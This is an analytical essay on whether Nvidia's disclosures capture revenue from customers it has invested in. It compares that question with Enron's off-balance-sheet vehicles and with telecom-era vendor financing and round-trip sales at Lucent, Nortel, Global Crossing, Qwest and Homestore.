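### Direct customers, indirect customers and renters

Nvidia calls companies that buy from it direct customers. They include server manufacturers, distributors, cloud companies and some AI model makers. Indirect customers buy Nvidia's products through direct customers, as CoreWeave does when it buys servers containing Nvidia's chips. A company can be both a direct and an indirect customer.

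The 10% figures cover only direct customers. Nvidia also says that a few indirect customers bring in much of its revenue, some of them 10% or more each, but it doesn't give their number or shares. It estimates their purchases from order information, product specifications and its own sales data, so it must have figures that it doesn't publish.

A company that rents computing power from a cloud provider is neither a direct nor an indirect customer of Nvidia. Nvidia says one such company, an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that is almost certainly OpenAI, contributed "a meaningful amount" of its revenue. Unlike "material", "meaningful" has no accounting definition. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion in the October quarter, so the word could describe 3% of that ($3.5 billion) or 15% ($17 billion).

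Suppose a chip supplier with $200 billion of annual revenue has invested in a young cloud company and a model maker. The cloud company buys $3 billion of chips directly from the supplier and another $9 billion of its chips in servers from three manufacturers. The model maker buys no chips and rents computing capacity from two large cloud companies in which the supplier has no stake. Each large cloud company buys $25 billion of the supplier's chips, including $10 billion to serve the model maker.

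Under ASC 280, the supplier would report two unnamed customers at 12.5% of revenue each. It would have no reason to mention the cloud company or the model maker, although their demand accounts for $32 billion of its sales. ASC 280 applies to sales between two parties, and in this example most of the money passes through a third party.

The threshold also rises in dollar terms as the supplier's revenue grows. Nvidia's revenue reached $293.6 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2027. If revenue in the last quarter only matches the October quarter's, a customer will have to buy about $41 billion of products in the year to reach 10%. OpenAI could spend all of Nvidia's $30 billion investment on chips bought directly from Nvidia and stay below the threshold.

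Customers below the threshold can still be very large. Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue between "Hyperscale", meaning the biggest clouds and consumer internet companies, and a second category for AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. In July it moved one unnamed company into Hyperscale because the company's business model had changed, and it recast the older figures to match. This raised Hyperscale revenue for the April quarter from $37.9 billion to $43.1 billion, so the company must have bought about $5.2 billion of products in those three months, or 6% of Nvidia's revenue. It had bought about $4.7 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Shareholders can work this out only because Nvidia changed its categories, and they still can't tell whether Nvidia owns shares in the company.

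### Dependence that could cause severe harm

ASC 275 requires a company to disclose a concentration, such as heavy reliance on one customer, if three conditions hold:

- The concentration exists at the date of the accounts.
- It exposes the company to a severe impact in the near term, which means within a year.
- It is at least reasonably possible that events causing the impact will happen in that time.

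A severe impact is one that would seriously disrupt the company's normal business, which is a higher bar than materiality. But companies must always treat the loss of a customer as reasonably possible, however good the relationship, so dependence on a customer always meets the third condition.

ASC 275 also covers groups of customers that share an economic weakness. Neoclouds and model makers arguably form such a group, since many of them need new money from investors to keep buying computing power. If investors became nervous, several of these customers could cut their orders at once. ASC 275 is therefore the accounting standard that comes closest to addressing the worry about circular deals.

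Even so, the standard requires only enough information to convey the general nature of the risk, which a company can do in a sentence without figures. In the notes to its July accounts, Nvidia writes that its revenue is concentrated among a limited number of customers and that its commitments and guarantees "are dependent on the performance of our customers and partners". These statements probably satisfy the standard, but they don't show whether the group accounts for 5% of revenue or 40%.

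### Known trends and risk factors

The auditor gives no opinion on what a company writes under Items 303 and 105. Item 303 covers management's discussion and analysis, where managers must describe known trends and uncertainties that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on revenue or profit. They must also explain anything they know of that could make past results a poor guide to future ones.

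This is the best legal basis for arguing that Nvidia should disclose how much of its revenue comes from companies it has funded. If customers can buy chips partly because Nvidia invests in them, its past growth may not continue when the investments stop. Nvidia's managers know which customers it has funded, and they already estimate what indirect customers buy. The SEC has told companies to give figures in this section where they are material and reasonably available.

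The case for requiring Nvidia to disclose more is weakest on whether a fall in revenue is reasonably likely. In July Nvidia was still short of supply, so it could probably have sold a failed start-up's chips to someone else. It will be less able to do that if the $279 billion it has committed to suppliers and manufacturing capacity ends the shortage. For now, describing the risk without figures is probably enough, and Nvidia does so when it writes that AI clouds' and model makers' difficulty raising money may affect its revenue growth.

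Item 105 requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky. The SEC discourages warnings that could apply to any company, but it doesn't require companies to estimate how likely a risk is or how much it would cost. Companies also have a legal reason to warn about many risks, because specific warnings can help protect them from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong.

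Nvidia added a long passage on its support for customers to the risk factors in its July 10-Q. It warns that these customers may "experience financial distress or insolvency", and that it may have to buy cloud capacity it can't use or resell. It also discloses that OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses on the Ohio guarantees, although "we may not recover amounts promptly or in full". The caution is justified, because Nvidia would need the money only after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent.

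Investors can learn from this passage what kinds of loss to expect, but not that one company's failure would cause several of them at once. Nvidia warns that demand depends on whether customers can keep investing in computing infrastructure, and separately that OpenAI might default. Nvidia does not mention in the passage that it owns shares in OpenAI, which would lose value at the same time.

Nvidia's frankest warning about its investments is in the management's discussion section of its 10-K, not in the risk factors. Nvidia wrote there that the start-ups it funds "may not become profitable in the near term, or at all", and in the same paragraph that some of them buy its products. The passage gives the amount invested, $17.5 billion, but not the amount of the purchases.

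### Revenue from companies that Nvidia has funded

No US accounting standard or SEC rule specifically requires a company to report its total revenue from companies it has funded. If a funded company is a related party, the seller must disclose its sales to that company. If a funded company accounts for at least 10% of the seller's revenue, the seller must report that customer's share but doesn't have to name it. The seller can include sales to any other funded company in its total revenue without disclosing them separately.

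Critics can also cite ASC 606, which requires companies to break revenue into categories that show how economic factors affect it, and gives type of customer as an example. Purchases by companies that Nvidia funds depend on its willingness to keep investing, while its other sales do not. But companies have wide freedom to choose the categories, and Nvidia can reasonably say that its split between the largest cloud providers and everyone else already separates rich customers from poorer ones.

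Nvidia has not volunteered the figure. It appears neither in the 10-K's discussion of major customers nor in the April and July 10-Qs.

Nvidia could fairly reply that the total depends on what it counts. For the supplier in the example, three reasonable definitions give very different answers:

| Sales counted as revenue from funded companies | $ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Chips they bought directly | 3 | 1.5% |
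| Those, plus chips they bought inside servers | 12 | 6% |
| Those, plus chips other clouds bought to serve them | 32 | 16% |

The last line is the hardest to measure. A large cloud provider can move chips from one tenant to another every day, so the supplier would have to rely on what the provider told it. The narrowest figure is precise, but it would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic almost entirely and might reassure shareholders more than it should.

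Even the widest figure would not show how much of its own sales the supplier had paid for. If the supplier owned 1% of the model maker and outside investors had supplied nearly all the money, the figure would still include all $20 billion of the related chip sales. Nvidia could address this without naming customers by publishing its sales under each definition beside the cash it had put into the same companies that year.

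## What Enron did and how far the comparison with Nvidia holds

Enron was a Texas energy trader that reported $100.8 billion of revenue for 2000. It gave dollar amounts for its related-party dealings in the notes to its accounts, but such figures do little for shareholders who can't tell what they mean. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, less than a month after admitting that it had misstated its profits and debts since 1997. Critics have likened Nvidia's deals with its customers to Enron's, and Nvidia has told Wall Street that the comparison is wrong.

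The best early account of Enron's methods is *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a committee of Enron's own board. The committee could not compel anyone to testify, and Andrew Fastow, the finance chief at the centre of the affair, declined to discuss most of it. But the committee had Enron's internal documents and, because the board had appointed it, little reason to exaggerate the company's failings.

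### Chewco and the missing 3%

Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave a financing vehicle out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the vehicle and kept money at risk in it equal to at least 3% of the vehicle's assets. The other 97% could be debt guaranteed by the company itself.

Since 1993 Enron had run an investment partnership called JEDI jointly with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Because the two shared control, Enron did not consolidate JEDI. In November 1997 Enron arranged to buy CalPERS out for $383 million, and it needed a new partner to keep JEDI's debt off its own balance sheet. It set up Chewco, named after the Star Wars character Chewbacca, under Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow. Chewco raised the money as follows:

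| Source | $ million |
|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays, guaranteed by Enron | 240 |
| Advance from JEDI itself | 132 |
| "Equity loans" from Barclays | 11.4 |
| Kopper | 0.1 |

Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity, and Enron could not find an outside investor. The paperwork for the "equity loans" let Barclays treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity, which was not unusual then. But Barclays also demanded $6.6 million of cash as security, so that much of its money was not at risk. That left at most $4.9 million of equity at risk, or 1.3% of Chewco's total capital.

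When Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, re-examined the deal in 2001, they concluded that a $6.6 million shortfall meant Enron should have consolidated both Chewco and JEDI from the start. Doing so would have added $711 million of debt to Enron's 1997 accounts.

Fastow had first proposed to run Chewco himself. Lawyers told him that Enron would then have to report his role in its proxy statement, so Kopper, who was too junior to trigger the rule, took the job. Kopper invested $125,000. He and a friend received more than $10 million when Enron bought Chewco out in 2001.

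### The finance chief's partnerships

In 1999 Enron's board let Fastow, the company's chief financial officer, set up and manage two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that would do business with Enron. Outside investors supplied most of the money. Enron's managers argued that Fastow knew the company's assets and could buy them quickly. The arrangement put him on both sides of each deal, and he made more than $30 million from the partnerships.

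Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001), which announced the restatement on 8 November, lists 24 business relationships with the partnerships. These relationships added a net $578 million to Enron's pre-tax earnings. In one, LJM2 paid $30 million in December 1999 for 75% of a power plant in Poland, and Enron recorded a $16 million gain. Three months later Enron and an affiliate bought the stake back for $31.9 million. Including a $750,000 fee, LJM2 made about 9% in a quarter.

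If Enron had promised LJM2 in advance that LJM2 would not lose money, the sale of the plant was really a short-term loan from LJM2 with the plant as security, and Enron should not have recorded a gain. Powers and colleagues found some evidence of such promises in three deals that Enron later reversed. They also found that Enron bought back five of the seven assets it sold to the partnerships in late 1999.

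Enron's sale of unused optical fibre to LJM2 in June 2000 looks more like a circular deal. Enron lent LJM2 $70 million of the $100 million price and recorded a $67 million profit. LJM2 later sold some of the fibre to telecom companies and the rest to a new vehicle, then repaid the loan. But Enron had guaranteed some of the new vehicle's lenders through a derivative, so it could still lose $61 million.

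In the sale, Enron made a large profit, lent the buyer most of the price and then supported the buyer's lenders. Nvidia now does much the same for its customers. But Enron's own finance chief ran the buyer. When Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, managers who answer to other shareholders have to agree that the chips are worth the price.

### Hedging with Enron's own shares

Enron held stakes in young companies and, like Nvidia today, included changes in their value in its profit. After large gains on these stakes, it used four vehicles called the Raptors to protect itself against a fall in their value. Three of the Raptors held mainly Enron's own shares, or contracts to receive them. The fourth held mainly a claim on shares in a company Enron had founded.

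Suppose a company holds $300 million of shares in a start-up and gives a vehicle $200 million of its own shares. In return, the vehicle promises to make good any fall in the start-up's value. The start-up's shares then halve:

| $ million | Company's own shares hold their price | Company's own shares also halve |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the start-up | 150 | 150 |
| What the vehicle can pay | 150 | 100 |
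| Loss the company reports | 0 | 50 |
| Loss its shareholders really bear | 150 | 150 |

A hedge protects shareholders only if an outside party's money covers the loss. The vehicle can pay only with what the company gave it, so the shareholders bear the whole loss with or without the hedge.

The first Raptor vehicle, called Talon, held $30 million from LJM2 and Enron shares and share contracts worth about $537 million. Before any hedging began, Enron paid Talon $41 million for an option on Enron's own shares. LJM2 then took out $41 million, which recovered its investment with a profit and left it with little to lose. Enron's directors had some warning. Someone at the finance committee meeting in May 2000, apparently the corporate secretary, noted that the plan "does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility", meaning swings in reported profit.

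Enron also backdated the hedges. It agreed most of them in mid-September 2000 but dated them 3 August, the day shares in Avici Systems, one of its largest holdings, peaked. That hid almost $75 million of losses in a single quarter.

From July 2000 to September 2001, Enron reported $1.5 billion of pre-tax earnings, excluding the cost of closing the Raptors. Powers and colleagues calculate that it would have reported $429 million without the Raptors. The hedges failed when Enron's share price and its investments fell together. In March 2001 Enron added more than $800 million of contracts for its own shares to the vehicles. It closed them that September and announced a $544 million loss in October.

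### Loans reported as operating cash

Paper gains bring in no cash, and analysts were watching Enron's cash flow. The SEC alleged that Enron used "prepays" to close the growing gap between its operating earnings and its cash from operations. In an ordinary prepaid contract, a buyer pays now for gas that the seller will deliver later. Enron arranged offsetting trades that cancelled the price risk, so it owed a bank a fixed sum plus interest.

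That is a loan, so the cash belongs under financing activities. Enron reported it under operating activities instead, according to the SEC's complaint against J.P. Morgan Chase. J.P. Morgan Chase and Citigroup later settled with the SEC, which said their deals had also helped Enron understate its debt.

For 2000, Enron reported $4.8 billion of cash from operations and net income of $979 million. That gap should have puzzled shareholders, but most people find high operating cash reassuring and don't ask where it came from.

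### The restatement

The corrections announced in November 2001 changed four years of annual accounts:

| $ million | Net income as reported | Net income restated | Debt as reported | Debt restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 9 | 6,254 | 6,965 |
| 1998 | 703 | 590 | 7,357 | 7,918 |
| 1999 | 893 | 643 | 8,152 | 8,837 |
| 2000 | 979 | 847 | 10,229 | 10,857 |

The restatement raised Enron's debt for 2000 by only 6% and cut its profit by 13%, changes that look modest given the scandal's reputation. One reason is that the restated profit still included $532 million of pre-tax earnings from the Raptors. In its accounting for the Raptors, Enron corrected only how it had recorded the shares and share contracts it gave them in exchange for promises to pay, an error that had inflated shareholders' equity by $1 billion.

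The largest correction for 1997, which was unrelated to Chewco, came from $51 million of adjustments that Andersen had proposed that year. Enron had left them out as immaterial, though they came to almost half of its reported profit. In 1999 the SEC's staff warned against this kind of reasoning in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99.

### What readers could learn from the footnote

Enron described the partnerships and the Raptors in Note 16 to its accounts for 2000. It wrote that it had dealt with limited partnerships whose manager was "a senior officer of Enron", and called them all "the Related Party". It did not name Fastow or LJM, or say how much he earned.

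In the note, Enron disclosed that it had given newly formed "Entities" $1.2 billion of assets, including its own shares and rights to more. It had also agreed derivatives with them covering $2.1 billion of investments and recorded about $500 million of revenue, which offset falls in the value of its stakes. Enron's income before tax that year was $1.4 billion, so a careful reader could work out that more than a third of it came from vehicles to which Enron had given its own shares.

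Few people did, because Enron left out facts they needed to understand the numbers. It disclosed paying $123 million for options on 21.7 million of its own shares, but not that they were puts, which pay off if the price falls. It reported sales to the partnerships, but not that it had bought some of the same assets back. Even with months of work and access to Enron's files, Powers and colleagues could not match some passages in the disclosures to actual transactions. They concluded that the partnerships were never secret, but that Enron had worked to say as little as possible about them.

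Enron also assured readers that the terms of its related-party deals were "reasonable compared to those which could have been negotiated with unrelated third parties". The standard in force at the time, now ASC 850, allowed such a claim only if the company had evidence for it. Powers and colleagues found none. Someone had written "need positive evidence" beside the claim on a draft of the previous year's report.

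### What each reform would now catch

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, and FASB rewrote several standards at about the same time. Most of the changes answer something that Enron did:

| Rule | What it requires | What Enron did |
|---|---|---|
| FIN 46R (2003), now in ASC 810 | A company consolidates a vehicle if it has the power to run it and a significant share of its risks | Left out Chewco, JEDI and the Raptors |
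| FIN 45 (2002), now ASC 460 | A guarantor records a liability and states the most it might pay | Guaranteed Chewco's $240 million loan |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 401 | Companies explain material off-balance-sheet arrangements | Propped up the Raptors with its own shares |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 402 | Companies may not lend money to their directors or executives, with few exceptions | Lent money to its president, Jeffrey Skilling, and its chairman, Kenneth Lay |
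| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | Managers assess financial controls and, at large companies, auditors test them | Neglected the checks on Fastow's deals |
| FASB's 2003 change to the cash flow rules, now in ASC 230 | Cash from a derivative that contains a sizeable loan counts as financing | Reported prepays as operating cash |

Under the original FIN 46R test, which was based on losses, Enron would clearly have had to consolidate the Raptors. Today's test also depends on power, and LJM2 formally managed Talon. Enron could not have used that to avoid consolidation, because ASC 810 treats a company's officers and related parties as possible agents of the company. Enron would have had a better argument if Talon's manager had no ties to it.

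The disclosures required under Section 401 have become harder for shareholders to find. The SEC at first made companies describe off-balance-sheet arrangements in a separate section of their reports. Since its 2020 changes, companies can spread this information through the management discussion.

Section 402 would not have stopped Fastow, because it bans loans, not conflicts of interest. No federal rule forbids a finance chief from running a partnership that trades with the company. Stock exchanges require independent directors to review such dealings, but Enron's directors knew of the conflict when they approved his role.

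A control audit would probably have helped more. Enron had promised its board that senior executives would review every LJM deal, but Skilling's signature line on the approval sheet for the first Raptor was blank. Nobody on the board or in senior management asked Fastow how much he earned until October 2001. An auditor who had to test Enron's controls should have noticed both failures. But auditors can only test what they know about. PwC approved Nvidia's controls for fiscal 2026, and Nvidia has since withdrawn that assurance because executives had not reported their relationships.

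Much of Enron's scheme would have been impossible if Enron and Andersen had followed the accounting rules of the time, so new rules were only part of the remedy. Chewco broke the 3% rule, and accounting principles already barred companies, with few exceptions, from recording gains on their own shares as profit.

### The dispute of November 2025

In November 2025 Michael Burry criticized Nvidia on X for its buybacks and for diluting shareholders with share-based pay, according to Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025). He also listed Nvidia among AI companies with "questionable revenue recognition due to customer investments", as iTiger's *NVIDIA Denies "Vendor Financing" Claims, But Short Sellers Remain Skeptical* reports. In the same week a little-known newsletter writer accused Nvidia of running a circular financing scheme.

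Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a seven-page reply over the weekend of 22 November. The company denied being like Enron and defended the long working life of its chips, which matters to lenders that accept them as collateral. Burry stood by his analysis but rejected the label: "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco." Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*, reported the same comparison. Cisco sold real networking equipment to real customers during a boom that ended badly, so Burry was predicting a collapse in demand rather than alleging fraud.

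Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge had argued, according to TechSpot's summary, that CoreWeave and other neoclouds might serve Nvidia as Chewco served Enron, by taking on its risks. The Verge's *Nvidia's 'I'm Not Enron' memo has people asking a lot of questions* added that the neoclouds are convenient for Nvidia because they are separate companies with their debts on their own balance sheets.

This describes the economics fairly, but the Chewco label is misleading. Enron could not find an outsider to put $11.5 million into Chewco, while CoreWeave has public shareholders, files its own accounts with the SEC and has founders who can outvote Nvidia. CoreWeave's losses would fall mainly on people who chose to invest in it, whereas Enron's shareholders bore JEDI's debts without knowing it.

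Jim Chanos, a short seller who had bet against Enron, worried about the accounts of Nvidia's customers. He told Yahoo Finance that Meta and xAI were buying chips with off-balance-sheet debt, which Enron's vehicles had also used. The concern about xAI has since weakened because its owner, SpaceX, now reports the Valor leases as debt.

### Nvidia's claims and its later filings

The memo is an unaudited statement to analysts and describes Nvidia as it stood in November 2025. Several of its claims were sound then but have since become outdated.

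In a memo quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, Nvidia wrote that it does not use special purpose entities "to hide debt and inflate revenue". No filing since then contradicts this. But Nvidia now has money in vehicles that borrow to buy its chips, including the Valor fund, and it could lose up to $4.7 billion on vehicles that it does not consolidate. Nothing published suggests that Nvidia secretly runs them. The denial holds if it is only about hidden debt, but it would now be wrong if it meant that Nvidia has no dealings with such vehicles.

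Nvidia also told analysts that it had given one guarantee, worth at most $860 million, with $470 million in escrow against it. Its guarantees now total $108.5 billion, about 126 times as much. Escrow covered 55% of the original guarantee but now covers only a fifth of the $3.5 billion that Nvidia has guaranteed for AI clouds, and Nvidia mentions no escrow for the Ohio site. Even in November 2025, the guarantee was not Nvidia's only support, because it had already promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. That promise counts as a purchase commitment in the accounts.

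Nvidia's weakest claim, reported in Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*, was that it does not engage in vendor financing. The claim could be defended if the term covered only loans to customers. But the term is usually broader, and Nvidia was already investing in its customers and guaranteeing one of their obligations. It has since also promised to rent their capacity and offered payment terms of up to a year. Customers' unpaid bills to Nvidia equalled about 51 days of sales in January 2026 and 60 days in July.

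Nvidia's claim that AI start-ups have other sources of money has held up best. Nvidia said that it neither controls the companies it invests in nor provides most of their financing, and The American Bazaar reports that it described AI start-ups as relying mainly on outside investors. Nvidia supplied $30 billion of the $110 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 round, or 27%, which fits the claim, although Amazon also sells computing power to OpenAI.

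The memo described the investments as a small fraction of Nvidia's revenue. That was reasonable for fiscal 2026, when net additions to private holdings came to 8% of revenue. In the six months to July 2026, the share rose to 17%, or 24% including listed shares. An analyst who relied on the memo would have needed to revisit it within a few months.

### Enron and Nvidia feature by feature

| | Enron | Nvidia |
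|---|---|---|
| Entities outside the accounts | Three that broke the rules then in force | Several financing vehicles, with no known breach |
| Executives' private interests | The finance chief made more than $30 million from partnerships that traded with the company | Unreported relationships under investigation, with no published evidence of a financial stake |
| Who bears the losses | Enron, while its accounts showed a hedge | Outside investors and Nvidia together, with Nvidia alone behind its guarantees |
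| Cash from operations | 4.9 times net income in 2000 | About 63% of net income in the six months to July 2026 |
| Related-party disclosure | Sums without their meaning | Few names, and no sales figures for the companies it has funded |

New evidence about executives' financial interests could do Nvidia the most damage. Fastow profited directly from terms that hurt Enron. Nothing published so far suggests that Jensen Huang made money from Megaspeed. But Enron's board believed it understood Fastow's interests until it asked him for the figures, and the investigation at Nvidia is unfinished.

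On losses, the closest parallel to the Raptors is OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia for certain payments under the Ohio guarantees. Like Enron's vehicles, OpenAI would be least able to pay when Nvidia needed the money. But Enron booked its hedges as profit to cancel real losses, whereas Nvidia has warned shareholders that it may not recover the money in full. Nvidia's listed stakes also have no such protection. Shareholders should worry if Nvidia ever buys protection against losses on its stakes from a company it has funded.

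Nvidia's net income for the half-year was about $118 billion, but its operations brought in only $74.4 billion in cash. Two items are large enough to account for the gap: $23.7 billion of gains on shares, which bring in no operating cash, and a $24.6 billion rise in what customers owe. Profit that exceeds operating cash is a common warning sign, and Enron borrowed to hide this kind of gap. Nvidia reports it openly, which is evidence against an Enron-style fraud but not against optimistic accounting or generous credit to customers.

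Circular deals still make Nvidia's operating cash flow look stronger, as in the $10 billion example. Enron's prepays also inflated operating cash flow, by including money that belonged in the financing section. But Enron had to misreport a loan to do this, while Nvidia can follow the rules and report its purchases of customers' shares under investing activities.

Enron had to publish dollar amounts for its dealings with the LJM partnerships because they were related parties, so a careful reader could compare that $500 million of revenue with Enron's profit. Nvidia does not publish such figures for OpenAI or CoreWeave. They probably aren't related parties of Nvidia, so it isn't required to.

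## Vendor financing and round-trip sales in the telecom boom

Nvidia's sales to customers it finances have closer precedents in the telecom boom of the late 1990s than in Enron. The network equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent new phone and internet companies money to buy their products. Global Crossing, Qwest and the website operator Homestore sent money out and got it back, mainly to improve their reported figures. The loans ended in heavy losses, while Qwest's and Homestore's deals led to fraud charges, so it matters which kind of deal Nvidia's sales resemble.

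### Lucent's and Nortel's loans to new carriers

Lucent, which AT&T spun off in 1996, sold equipment to established phone companies and to young carriers with little revenue. Some customers would consider a supplier only if it arranged their financing. Most of the figures below come from Lucent's *Form 10-K* (2001). The 1999 promises come from Redfield's *Lucent Technologies Research Report* (2001), which quotes an earlier filing.

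| Lucent, years to 30 September ($ billion) | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 27.0 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Loans and guarantees promised to customers | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| Promises as a share of revenue | 28% | 28% | 25% |
| Amount customers had used | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Set aside for bad debts and customer loans | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Cash from operations | −1.6 | −0.7 | −3.4 |

Lucent cut the financing it had promised customers by a third in fiscal 2001, but the amount they had used rose by half, presumably because other lenders were turning them away. Winstar, an American wireless carrier, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and the Australian phone company One.Tel collapsed a month later. These two and one other customer accounted for about $1.3 billion of the $2.2 billion that Lucent set aside for losses that year. By September it had reserves of $2.1 billion against the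 $3.0 billion that customers had used, so it expected to lose about 70%.

Nortel, a Canadian competitor, had promised customers $4.1 billion of credit at the end of 2000, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. That was roughly 15% of its revenue, about half the percentage at Lucent. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, a carrier that went bankrupt in October 2000, and the highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. Another customer, Leap Wireless, also had trouble meeting its obligations, according to IT World Canada's *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model*. In 2001 Nortel took a $767 million charge for unpaid bills and customer loans, according to Tech Monitor.

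Bad loans caused only a small part of the damage to equipment makers. Lucent's gross profit fell by $9.7 billion in fiscal 2001, more than four times what it set aside for bad debts. The largest drop in Lucent's American sales came from AT&T, an established company, which cut its purchases by $1.7 billion. Nortel lost $27 billion in 2001 on revenue of $17.5 billion, according to ITBusiness.ca.

Lucent's shareholders could see how much the company had promised to lend, but not how likely it was to get the money back. Redfield, an accountant who analysed Lucent in January 2001, quoted the totals and wrote, "First glance, things look okay here." He rated the shares a strong buy for investors who could tolerate risk. The total had barely changed in a year, and in the passages he quoted Lucent did not name the borrowers or describe their finances. Treasury & Risk (2002) reported that Lucent's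 sales staff had been pursuing revenue regardless of warnings about customers' credit.

Lucent also had a problem unrelated to bad loans. The SEC alleged that the company had wrongly recorded $1.148 billion of revenue in fiscal 2000, about 4% of the total, and that in at least ten deals its executives and staff had improperly granted customers credits and side agreements or had failed to disclose them.

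### Global Crossing's capacity swaps

Global Crossing built a worldwide fibre-optic network and sold other carriers the right to use a set amount of its capacity, often for more than 20 years. By early 2001 many carriers would buy only if Global Crossing bought a similar amount from them. According to the SEC's order against Global Crossing (2005), the two carriers in such a swap signed separate contracts and usually paid each other in full at once, so the payments largely cancelled out.

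Global Crossing had to spread the revenue from each sale over the life of the contract, so the swaps added almost nothing to its official profit. But investors mostly followed the company's own measures, "Cash Revenue" and an adjusted earnings figure, which counted the whole payment immediately. The swaps also improved operating cash flow, as in the $10 billion example, because Global Crossing reported its payments to the other carriers under investing activities.

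In the first quarter of 2001, Global Crossing reported operating cash flow of $21 million. Without the swaps, it would have reported an outflow of $354 million. In the second quarter, it reported adjusted earnings of $472 million, which would have been a loss of $43 million without the swaps. It would also have missed analysts' forecasts for both measures in both quarters.

Global Crossing told shareholders that it had received $375 million in the first quarter from customers to whom it had made "substantial capital commitments". The SEC found this disclosure inadequate because the company had not explained that its sales depended on its purchases, that it was relying more and more on swaps, or that the swaps left it with no extra cash to spend. In some deals it had paid for unfinished capacity, and in others it had not yet chosen which capacity it was buying.

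Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Three years later, the SEC issued an order over reporting failures, and the company accepted it without admitting the findings. Light Reading (2005) reported that the company paid no fine and that the SEC made no finding of fraud. Three executives agreed to pay $100,000 each. The Justice Department had already decided against criminal fraud charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Founder Escapes Charges in Global Crossing Failure*.

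### Qwest's secret promises

Qwest, a Denver phone company, also swapped capacity but recorded the full revenue at once. It could do that only if the buyer was committed to the specific capacity in the contract. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against seven Qwest executives, many buyers wanted the right to exchange the capacity later, so Qwest's executives promised this privately and hid it from the company's accountants. The complaint identifies seven such deals, on which Qwest recorded more than $366 million of revenue. In the largest, the British carrier Cable & Wireless bought $109 million of capacity it did not want, because Qwest had promised in a side letter to trade it for something else.

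Qwest also bought capacity it did not need so that other carriers would buy from it. It agreed to pay Enron $308 million for fibre on routes where it already had its own, although a Qwest analysis had found that most of Enron's fibre had only "scrap value". In return, Enron bought capacity from Qwest, which recorded $85.5 million of revenue. The companies signed the contracts on 1 October 2001 but dated them 30 September, the last day of the quarter. A review that November found that Qwest could use only a third of the $1 billion of international capacity it had accumulated.

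One Qwest deal looks more like Nvidia's agreements with cloud companies. Qwest sold KMC Telecom $450 million of equipment and then bought internet services from it, according to Tech Monitor. InternetNews' *SEC Opens Informal Inquiry into Qwest* reported that the SEC's early inquiry covered this deal and equipment sales to other customers that Qwest bought services from or had helped fund with equity.

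Qwest's shares fell from a high of $64 in 2000 to $1.11 in August 2002. The SEC (2004) charged Qwest with fraudulently recording more than $3.8 billion of revenue, and it paid a $250 million penalty without admitting the charges. The SEC also accused Qwest of failing to disclose a related-party transaction with the Anschutz Company.

### Homestore and AOL

Homestore ran property websites and sold advertising on them. In the first half of 2001 it paid suppliers $49.8 million for products and services at inflated prices. The suppliers then spent $45.1 million on advertising with AOL, the internet company. AOL bought advertising from Homestore, which recorded $36.7 million of revenue. Homestore paid out about $1.36 for each dollar of this revenue, according to figures from the SEC (2002).

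The Los Angeles Business Journal describes one round-trip deal that shareholders alleged in a lawsuit. Homestore paid $2.03 million to a company called SFX for "worthless technology". SFX kept $30,000 and spent the rest on advertising with AOL, which owed half of that sum to Homestore under a marketing deal. Homestore treated the technology as an investment, so the payment did not immediately count as an expense.

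Homestore overstated its advertising revenue by $46 million, or 64%, in the first three quarters of 2001. Three executives agreed to plead guilty, but the SEC did not charge the company because it had reported the misconduct and cooperated. A court later overturned the conviction of Stuart Wolff, Homestore's former chief executive, according to Inman's *AOL case complicates Stuart Wolff retrial* (2009).

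AOL had been funding its own advertising sales in much the same way. According to the SEC (2005), it gave customers the means to buy advertising they would not otherwise have bought. Much of the advertising ran in leftover space, but customers seldom complained because AOL was funding the purchases. AOL's parent company, Time Warner, paid a $300 million penalty and agreed to remove about $500 million of advertising revenue from its past accounts. The cable company Charter Communications made similar round-trip deals with its set-top box suppliers.

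### How to tell a bad loan from a sham sale

Lucent and Homestore both supplied money that came back to them as sales. Three questions help to separate the two cases:

1. Did the buyer need the goods and use them?
2. Could the buyer have paid with money from elsewhere?
3. Did the two sides agree on terms that they kept from accountants or shareholders?

| | Goods needed and used | Other money available | Undisclosed terms |
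|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent's and Nortel's loans | Mostly | Often not | None known in the loans themselves |
| Global Crossing's swaps | Partly | Unclear | That its sales depended on its purchases |
| Qwest's swaps | Partly | Unclear | Promises to exchange the capacity |
| Homestore's loop | Hardly at all | Not for these purchases | The whole arrangement |

Whether a buyer has money besides the seller's is better evidence of whether the sales will continue than of whether they are real. It does not distinguish Lucent from Homestore, because the buyers in both cases relied on the seller's cash. Lucent's sales to Winstar were real but ended when Winstar ran out of credit.

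The better test of whether a sale was real is whether the buyer used the goods. ASC 606's commercial-substance condition partly overlaps with this test, but it concerns the seller's future cash flows rather than the buyer's needs. Even a real loan can lead a customer to buy too much. ITBusiness.ca reported that some people blamed Nortel's generous financing for leaving customers with stockpiles of equipment.

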